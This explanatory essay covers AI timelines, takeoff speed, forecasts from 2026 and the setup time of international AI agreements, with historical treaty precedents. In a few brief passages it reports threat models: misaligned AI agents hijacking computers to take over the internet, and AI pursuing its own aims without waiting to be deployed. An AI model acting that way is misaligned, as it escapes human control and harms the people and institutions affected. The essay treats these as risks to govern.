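# AI timelines, takeoff speed and the value of international AI agreements

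## What are AI timelines and takeoff speed, and what would states agree on?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A careful forecast gives a range of dates with probabilities instead of a single year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. The end point is superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts, with a fast takeoff taking months or less and a slow one taking years or decades.

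AI timelines and takeoff speed matter to governments considering an international agreement on advanced AI because states need time to notice a danger, negotiate, and build ways to check on one another. The timeline is their estimate of how long they have before very capable AI exists. Takeoff speed determines how much changes each month after that, and so how much a late start or a cheating rival would hurt them.

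### Why timelines and takeoff speed are separate

A person can expect AGI within two years and still expect the world to look much the same for decades afterwards. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra attributes much of today's disagreement about catastrophic risk to people who hold both views. A decade ago, she recalls, people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might be as close as twenty years. Now even many people who doubt the danger expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that these doubters expect a very slow takeoff, with a very short timeline to AGI but a very long one to AI transforming the real world.

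She measures takeoff by progress in physical technology to make the disagreement clear. Her baseline is the average pace, over roughly the last twenty years, at which scientists and engineers made discoveries and improved processes in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that some time in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of those scientists, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields will then make in each calendar year. Because everyone assumes the same date of automation, any difference in their answers is a difference about takeoff.

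On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that speed up the next round. Vastly superhuman AI follows within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, but then makes centuries' worth of human progress in a few more months, or even days. On the slow view, this feedback loop cannot start until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. Progress is then more gradual, and outsiders see physical signs of it before AI fully automates science, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. On the third view, which Cotra attributes to most sceptics, there is no takeoff, and automated science either makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from stagnating.

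Takeoff speed matters to states because it determines how much technological progress separates a leader from its rivals. If technology advances at the old pace, a country with a six-month lead is half a year of progress ahead. If technology advances by 400 old-pace years in each calendar year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the same lead amounts to two centuries of progress. Cotra argues that a lead of that size in weapons would probably give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it impose its will on all others. Her case for slowing down also depends on takeoff speed. A delay is very valuable if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives, but not very valuable if there is no takeoff.

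### Older measures of takeoff

Earlier writers measured takeoff differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time from AGI to superintelligence, but Cotra finds both terms too vague to assign dates to. In a 2018 blog post, the researcher Paul Christiano used the growth of world economic output.

Tom Davidson built the most detailed of the older models for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and described its results in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model mainly tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI that could do all the tasks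 would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and thought a hundredfold possible. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at a steady fivefold a year, and two years at a hundredfold. The gap might also be far smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which would correspond to only about ten times the training compute. AI would cross that gap in six months at a hundredfold a year, so progress can be smooth and still very fast.

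Davidson estimated that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is about a 25% chance that takeoff takes less than one year, a 50% chance that it takes less than three, and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten. He guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. He called the probabilities "not robust", and they are also dated, since he thought AGI was unlikely by 2030.

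His distinction between a takeoff in capabilities and a takeoff in impact has held up better. Even if AI went from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, he expected businesses and governments to need about ten years to use it across the economy, provided that it reliably did what people wanted. He expected this delay because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers resist being replaced, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. But AI that pursued its own aims might not wait for people to deploy it, and he expected its impact to grow faster than its capabilities. Similarly, on Cotra's fast view, AI capabilities would grow quickly but smoothly, while people outside the AI companies would see little change at first and then a great deal.

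Timelines and takeoff speed are separate but related. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably have longer timelines too. In Davidson's model, one reason is that if AGI takes less computing power to build than he assumed, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is also shorter. When he lowered the requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff under one year rose from 25% to 40%. An older forum post, *gradual take off implies shorter timelines*, argues for the opposite relation, but it holds the difficulty of AGI fixed. For a given difficulty, a gradual takeoff means that useful AI appears earlier and helps with the remaining research. The two claims are compatible because the first one lets the difficulty vary. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post from 2023, argues that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff likelier,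 partly because developers can coordinate more easily while there are few of them.

### What the forecasts of 2026 are forecasts of

AI timeline forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they are for different milestones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that begins inside the AI companies. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually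 all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The group's broadest statement is about "smarter-than-human" AI and appears in *AI 2040*, its scenario recommending a deal between the United States and China.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts what he calls Powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He avoids the term AGI.

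*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses the strictest definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

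| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Powerful AI | Amodei, June 2026 | Likely if present trends last "only a year or two longer" |
| Smarter-than-human AI | AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | Probably within 1 to 10 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely during 2027 |
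| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AGI on the panel's definition | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts, April–May 2026 | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AGI on the panel's definition | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Median 2047 |

The survey's organisers asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The definition also delays the date, because a company could have Top-Expert-Dominating AI in its own data centres for some time before it sold the AI, or before the price fell far enough to meet the definition. The two-decade gap is too large for definitions to explain, so most of it must be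 real disagreement.

Lifland and colleagues also attach a condition to their November forecast, which assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An effective agreement to slow down would break that assumption, so if governments acted on the forecast and delayed the milestone, the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

The recent record of forecasts favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had been much too slow, AI experts less so, and company leaders slightly too fast. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one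 in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also found that her forecasts had been too low. In January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from five, though the margin of error was wide, from about 5 hours to 66.

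Eighteen months of underestimates on test scores and company revenue are limited evidence about the year 2050. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So far, AI abilities have grown faster than predicted, while effects on the wider economy have not. This fits a short timeline with a slow takeoff in impact, but also the fast-takeoff view, in which the outside world changes little until late.

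The early forecasts also change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, all the forecasters in the group expected one in 2027, mainly because of an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warned that they had published the post in a hurry and it might contain modelling errors. A government that had planned around the August figure would have had to revise its plans within three months.

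Fewer forecasts give dates for takeoff itself. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI in the research, they expected it to take longer still, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

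Some warnings about timing concern a particular harm rather than AGI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Someone who rejects every date in the table could still accept this warning and want an agreement because of it.

### What states might agree on

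The proposals under discussion range from a telephone line to a complete stop.

- An incident channel lets governments warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. It limits nobody's research. In September 2026 the White House announced steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauded.
- Shared principles commit governments to common aims without saying exactly what each must do. One example is the rule that Amodei proposes for a coalition of democracies, whose members would have to reject the use of AI for repression.
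- Testing standards settle which dangers developers must test for and how. In the same essay he wants mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Countries would keep their own regulators but make their standards compatible.
- Limits on compute or pace restrict development itself. Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. An agreement could cap how much of it goes into one model, or restrict how far AI may take over the work of improving AI. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to accept limits on the rate of unchecked progress first, with governments then seeking coordination with authoritarian states as far as they can verify compliance.
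- A full halt stops the development of more capable AI for a fixed period or until the parties meet some condition. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely.

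An agreement can pass through up to four stages. Governments first have to recognise the risk. Amodei recalls that this was hard a few years ago, when people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. States then hold talks to settle who owes what to whom. The third stage is ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Even ordinary legislation can take Congress several years, in which AI can go, in Amodei's words, "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". The last stage is putting verification into practice, so that each party can check that the others keep to the agreement. This requires trained people and access to the right buildings and records. An agreement's setup time runs from the start of talks until its limits and checks are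 working. It excludes the first stage, which has no fixed length.

The modest agreements skip some of the four stages. Two governments can open a hotline without ratifying anything, and a declaration of principles usually has no inspectors. Testing standards need domestic law and competent testers in each country, but a government can start on both before its neighbours do. A halt or a limit on compute generally needs all four stages, because a party that complies while a rival secretly continues will fall behind, and how far depends on takeoff speed. If there is no takeoff, a year of undetected cheating gains the cheat about a year of ordinary progress, and the others can hope to catch up. In a fast takeoff, a few months of cheating might create a lead that the others can't close, so the checks would have to catch a violation within weeks.

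## Does an early arrival make an agreement urgent or futile?

Some people who expect very capable AI soon conclude that governments must start work on an international agreement at once, since every year of delay leaves less time in which limits on AI could still matter. Others conclude that a serious agreement can't be working before the danger arrives, so people should put their effort elsewhere.

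In the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) drew both conclusions. The post advised being wary of large-scale coordination if AGI comes before 2030, because it involves many actors and usually takes a long time to have any effect. But it also advised anyone whose plans depended on such coordination to start building the coalitions immediately.

### The case for urgency

In May 2026 Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help. If governments had opened talks that month on an agreement that took three years to set up, they would have finished in spring 2029, a few months after Clark's date.

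What an agreement can do also changes with time. Before AI can do AI research by itself, governments can limit the chips and staff that the research needs. Afterwards, they would have to deal with models that already exist, perhaps in several countries, and that are far easier to copy than to build.

Waiting for better evidence therefore has a downside. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a milder plan in which governments would only keep open the option of shutting down AI research later. It advises against this plan because MIRI is not confident that the situation will get much clearer before it is too late.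 When world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for the race to superintelligence to slow, Anthony Aguirre (2026), responding for the campaign group Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

Anthropic favours the option that MIRI rejects. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI, and they want people to start building the necessary systems now. A pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It could pause alone now, but Favaro and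 Clark think this would mostly change who was in the lead.

They then acknowledge that the main difficulty is time. The world has built verification regimes before, they write, for example under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but those took decades, and "We don't have that long."

### The case for futility

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) puts that remark first in his list of barriers, under the words "Time is the enemy of action". He takes three other barriers from Anthropic: developers can hide training runs more easily than armies can hide missile silos, checks must cover every serious developer in the world, and chipmakers must take part. He adds China, which he says the company never mentions in this context. He thinks that Beijing's interest in safeguards is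 largely an attempt to reduce the American lead, and that no global pause is possible without China.

Despite all this, Goldstein concludes that a collective attempt against steep odds is better than passivity. Amodei, equally impatient with the speed of politics, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree, but whom the hobbits are still trying to rouse.

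The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that at least one kind of agreement is futile. He thinks "insurmountable timing problems" and conflicting national interests make a priori governance, his term for treaties and institutions created before powerful AI exists, nearly impossible.

His argument about timing is that talks take months or years, and as governments learn what AI can do during that time, they keep changing their minds about which risks are real and which benefits they can't forgo. An agreement is a set of trades between risks and benefits, so each change reopens the trades. If the talks begin with deepfakes and copyright and end with weapons, the early compromises are of little use. Governments can't prepare for this by choosing the right negotiators, because nobody knows which issue will become urgent first. A team of national-security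 officials would have to start over if the first crisis were about jobs.

Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical consumer-market regulation. When AI became politically prominent, the Act became a question of economic policy that had some security implications and mattered for elections. Ministers and heads of government took over from ministry advisers. They had little reason to trust compromises that others had reached with different priorities, and the law almost failed.

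According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a three-year negotiation, from the 12-hour software tasks of early 2026 to tasks that take a person about three years of full-time work. Even if the trend does not last that long, the world would be very different by the time the negotiators finished.

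If Leicht is right, fast progress also lengthens the setup time. Suppose that talks need two uninterrupted years and start over whenever an important government changes its mind. If such changes happen at random, about once every two years, the talks will take an average of nearly three and a half years. If they happen about once a year, the average rises to more than six years.

But real talks seldom restart from nothing, and Leicht's best example, the AI Act, survived an awakening and became law. His argument also depends on how many awakenings are still to come. He complained that diplomats were not remotely aware of what was happening in AI, which is harder to say after the speeches at the United Nations. Governments that have already changed their minds about AI may have fewer reasons to do so again during a negotiation. Most of them, however, have yet to face large job losses or a serious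 attack by AI, and either could change their priorities again.

Leicht proposes instead to prepare for agreements that follow a crisis. He imagines governments reacting to a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous AI to rogue actors, an arms race that has become too expensive for its leaders, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. Governments would then need short, narrow proposals that they could adopt separately at a crisis summit. In advance, he wants experts to write these proposals and brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He admits that crisis diplomacy is dangerous, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning.

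This plan keeps international agreements but does much of the work before the talks, so the agreements take less time to set up. It fails if the first event that prompts governments to act also causes the irreversible damage.

### Could haste do harm?

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction in the United States. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that such efforts could leave the world less safe, because Congress could pass a national moratorium much sooner than diplomats could negotiate a treaty. Politicians with the votes for a moratorium would want to pass it before the presidential primaries, and would promise to deal with the international part later. Chips, money and talent would then gather in other countries, and AGI development could move to a single country that stayed outside the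 treaty. The bill would restrict chip exports to prevent this, but Leicht doubts that export controls would hold as supply chains moved.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the essay, disputes his political forecast. It argues that what centrist politicians accept today is a poor guide to what they will accept later, citing polling that shows public concern about AI growing faster than concern about any other issue. The reply's author also expects the American national security establishment to strongly oppose a one-sided pause, and the president either to veto it or to seek an international one. Leicht answered in the comments that this would require an improbable balance of power, with security officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or perhaps years while diplomats negotiated, yet not interested in killing it outright.

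Leicht seems to be right on that narrow point. But his objection applies to a country that stops first and negotiates afterwards. It does not apply to Anthropic's proposal, which is to open talks early while everyone is still building AI.

Other people who doubt that a halt can work would instead regulate how people use AI. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that governments should try to control the most dangerous uses, since drones and AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine changed the battlefield faster than any treaty could regulate them. The article adds that when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue with rival systems. Someone who wants a treaty quickly could cite the same episode, because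 it suggests that the chance to limit a capability passes soon after the first company has it.

### Is a short delay worth having?

Some people who grant that AI might be slowed still call slowing it futile, because they think it would only delay the disaster. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) summarises the objection as "you'll probably just die a few years later". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she quotes, thought that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

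Grace replies that even a year or two of delay could be very valuable. Researchers would keep working on safety in that time. Each year of delay gives humanity eight billion more person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries change often, so each year there is some chance that two hostile countries will become able to cooperate. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, and such a change might lead to further years of delay.

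She also doubts that the delay would be so short. She points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. Scientists in most countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though those countries have no explicit agreement to avoid it. She suspects the objection comes from a habit of treating every limited quantity as zero, which would imply that if people can't stop AI forever, they can't usefully stop it at all.

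These are good replies to the claim that a short delay is worthless, but they don't show that a treaty could be ready in time. Grace doesn't rely on one. Her ways of slowing AI include norms shared between companies, researchers who refuse dangerous work, and similar rules that countries adopt separately. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence. Measures like these could take effect much sooner than a treaty with inspectors. They would also be easier to abandon, and a country might gain far more from leading a fast takeoff than it ever could have from cloning.

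Grace grants one argument against slowing down early, which is that safety research may be more productive when researchers have more advanced AI to study. If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, they might do better to wait until then. That would be a reason to delay the pause, but not the preparations for it.

### One curve behind both arguments

The urgency and futility arguments both compare an agreement's setup time with the time left, and a simple model can represent them together. Suppose that an agreement takes L years to set up and that dangerous AI arrives after M years on average. Suppose also that, as long as it hasn't arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next month is always the same. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The chance that the agreement is working in time is then

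exp(−L/M),

where exp is the exponential function. Starting now instead of a year from now raises that chance by

exp(−L/M) × (1 − exp(−1/M)).

For an agreement that takes three years to set up, the results are as follows.

| Average wait for dangerous AI | Chance that the agreement is in time | Gain from starting a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 3.1 percentage points |
| 3 years | 37% | 10.4 points |
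| 5 years | 55% | 9.9 points |
| 10 years | 74% | 7.0 points |
| 30 years | 90% | 3.0 points |

Hurrying the talks helps little if AI is about a year away, because the agreement will probably be late whenever they begin. It also helps little if AI is about thirty years away, because the agreement will probably be ready in time even if governments waste a year. Hurrying helps most when the expected wait for AI is close to the time needed to set up the agreement. If setup takes three years, the gain is largest when the average wait is about three and a half years. Starting a year sooner then raises the chance that the agreement is ready in time by about 10.5 percentage points.

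A shorter forecast can reasonably make an agreement seem either more urgent or less useful. Someone who used to expect AI in thirty years and now expects it in five should be more eager to start talks. If the estimate instead falls from three years to one, they should expect less from starting talks early and have more reason to look for a quicker measure. Two people can therefore agree about when AI will arrive and still disagree about a treaty, if one thinks it would take two years to set up and the other thinks ten.

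The model can also represent Leicht's argument. If awakenings stretch a three-year negotiation to six years, and the average wait is five years, the chance of finishing in time falls from 55% to 30%.

### What the curve leaves out

The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows L or M. The model also covers only whether the agreement arrives in time, not how much good it does or what else people could have done with the effort. A 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify a lot of diplomacy, unless the same diplomats could achieve more by other means. Anyone who argues that an agreement is futile therefore has to name a better use of the diplomats' time, as Leicht does.

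Partial measures can work much sooner than a full agreement. If two governments can set up a hotline in three months and the average wait for AI is one year, the hotline has a 78% chance of being ready in time. Starting a year later lowers that chance by 49 percentage points. A hotline does far less than a treaty, but this forecast makes it extremely urgent, while a treaty that takes three years to set up looks nearly hopeless.

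Talks can also change the arrival date, which the model treats as fixed. If governments agreed on an interim limit that lengthened the average wait from three years to five, the chance of completing the full agreement in time would rise from 37% to 55%, a bigger improvement than a year's head start would bring. But companies that expected a limit might hurry to finish their most ambitious projects first, which would shorten the wait.

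The last omission is uncertainty about the forecast itself. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world. His 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

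Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will come before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being late. The same reasoning applies to a slow treaty, which would lose only part of its value on a forecast like his.

Even on a much more pessimistic forecast, a small chance of a long wait can account for most of an agreement's value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the average wait is one year and a 20% chance that it is thirty. An agreement that takes three years to reach then has about a 22% chance of being in time, and more than four-fifths of that chance comes from the long wait. Someone who planned only for the likelier case would put the chance at 5% and might give up, while someone who used the 6.8-year average of the two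 waits would put it at 64%.

A year of success may not be worth the same in each case, however. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, recommends weighting each possible date by its probability and by how much people could achieve if it were right. It assumes that if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, there will be no binding international agreements about it. Strategies that take a long time to work are worth most if AI comes later, but the note warns that people can't postpone all of that work without losing something. In the example with the two possible waits, starting now instead of next year adds only about three points, because neither wait is close to three years. The agreement's value in that example depends far more on whether governments are willing to persist than on the year they start.

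## How fast have states agreed after a crisis?

States have sometimes reached an agreement within months of a crisis and sometimes failed to reach one in decades. A new convention was in force six months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. But more than six years after Covid spread around the world, the treaty meant to prepare states for the next pandemic is still not in force.

For each case, the table gives the date of the shock that alarmed governments, the date they signed or adopted an agreement, and the date it entered into force, or became legally binding. The last two columns show the time elapsed since the shock.

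| Agreement | Shock | Signed or adopted | In force | Shock to signature | Shock to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | 8 months (10 until the link worked) |
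| Partial Test Ban Treaty | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 9 months | 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Covid pandemic, March 2020 | 20 May 2025 | Not in force | 5 years 2 months | Over 6½ years so far |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 23 years | 24½ years |
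| Chemical Weapons Convention | First large gas attacks, 1915 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 78 years | 82 years |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Never | Never | – | – |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | No single shock | No text yet | – | 13 years of discussion before drafting | – |

Governments signed three of these agreements within a year of the shock, but in each case they or their experts had already been working on the subject. The intervals in the table are therefore shorter than the setup times, which run from the start of talks.

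### Ten days in Moscow after eight years of talks

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. Negotiators finished it in ten days in July 1963, nine months after the standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. By then, governments had been discussing a test ban for eight years.

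An earlier shock started those discussions. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll that was almost twice as powerful as predicted. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, says the fallout caused radiation sickness among the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of an atoll. Talks began in May 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee of five countries, but they were hardly serious at first. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* says the superpowers' proposals of the early 1950s and the first Soviet proposal for a test ban were designed mainly to score propaganda points.

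Once the talks became serious, they stalled over inspection. Instruments could detect an underground explosion but not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that inspectors might have discovered that Soviet leaders had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver.

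While the diplomats argued, both superpowers observed a testing moratorium that began in November 1958 and lasted almost three years. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official history, describes how it broke down. American military leaders complained that it was delaying weapons development, and some in Washington worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it had resumed testing. A Soviet negotiator later said this was because the United States was ahead in weapons development. President Kennedy ordered new underground tests within a week, and American atmospheric tests followed from April 1962.

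In August 1962 the Americans and the British still offered to negotiate a ban on all tests, with inspections, but they also drafted an alternative treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. When the Cuban crisis came two months later, the text that the three governments eventually signed was nearly complete.

Even then, the crisis did not produce a treaty at once. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both called for progress on arms control in the letters that ended it. Their governments then spent the winter arguing about inspections again. In December Khrushchev accepted what he believed was an American offer of two to four inspections a year. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had suggested eight to ten. The conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present. The two sides were still disputing the number in March.

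The final round opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Khrushchev said he would permit no inspections, which ended any hope of a complete ban, so the negotiators turned to the draft from the previous August. The Soviets objected to only two clauses, one allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and one allowing a party to withdraw. Two days later the Americans gave up the first in return for the second. The Soviets also wanted a non-aggression pact, but they eventually agreed that the test ban need not depend on one. The parties initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

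The treaty took just over 11 months from the Cuban crisis, but eight years and five months from the first talks. In the exponential model above, with an average wait of three years, an agreement that takes just over 11 months has a 73% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes eight years and five months has a 6% chance. The 11-month figure applies only to governments that have already done most of the work on an agreement.

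The crisis may still have been essential, since in July 1963 Moscow accepted a draft it had not accepted the year before. But other things could also have changed Soviet minds in the nine months after the crisis.

### What the quick agreements have in common

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had also been proposed before the crisis. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces the idea to efforts in the 1950s to prevent surprise attack and accidental war. In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft treaty on general disarmament. In July the Soviet Union included a similar measure in its own draft, but would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme.

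Six weeks after the Cuban crisis, the United States proposed that states could adopt measures such as a hotline one at a time. Moscow accepted the hotline on 5 April 1963, according to a Nagasaki University working paper (Miller, 2020). The two governments signed a memorandum 11 weeks later, and the link, a pair of teletype terminals joined by cable and radio, was working 10 weeks after that. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward". It did not limit weapons or require inspectors. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards an AI incident hotline with China. The 1963 hotline is the closest precedent, and it suggests that two governments can have such a channel working within about five months once both want it.

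States agreed on a convention even faster after Chernobyl, though far more countries took part. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, called for such a convention on 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the accident. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July. By 15 August they had adopted two conventions by consensus, one on notification and one on emergency assistance.

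These experts also had earlier material to build on. Another group had recommended work on the subject in 1982, and the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) already covered which accidents to report and what to tell neighbouring countries. The guidelines were only advice, but after Chernobyl governments were willing to make much of the same subject matter a legal duty.

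The notification convention's rules on entry into force also saved time. It needed the consent of only three states and became binding on them thirty days later, so they did not have to wait for countries with slower parliaments. A government could consent simply by signing, if its own law allowed. To meet the October date, three states must have consented this way almost as soon as the convention opened for signature. A low threshold works for a duty to warn, because a warning is useful even if some countries have not promised to give one. It would work less well for a limit on AI development, which a government might refuse to accept until its main rivals had accepted it.

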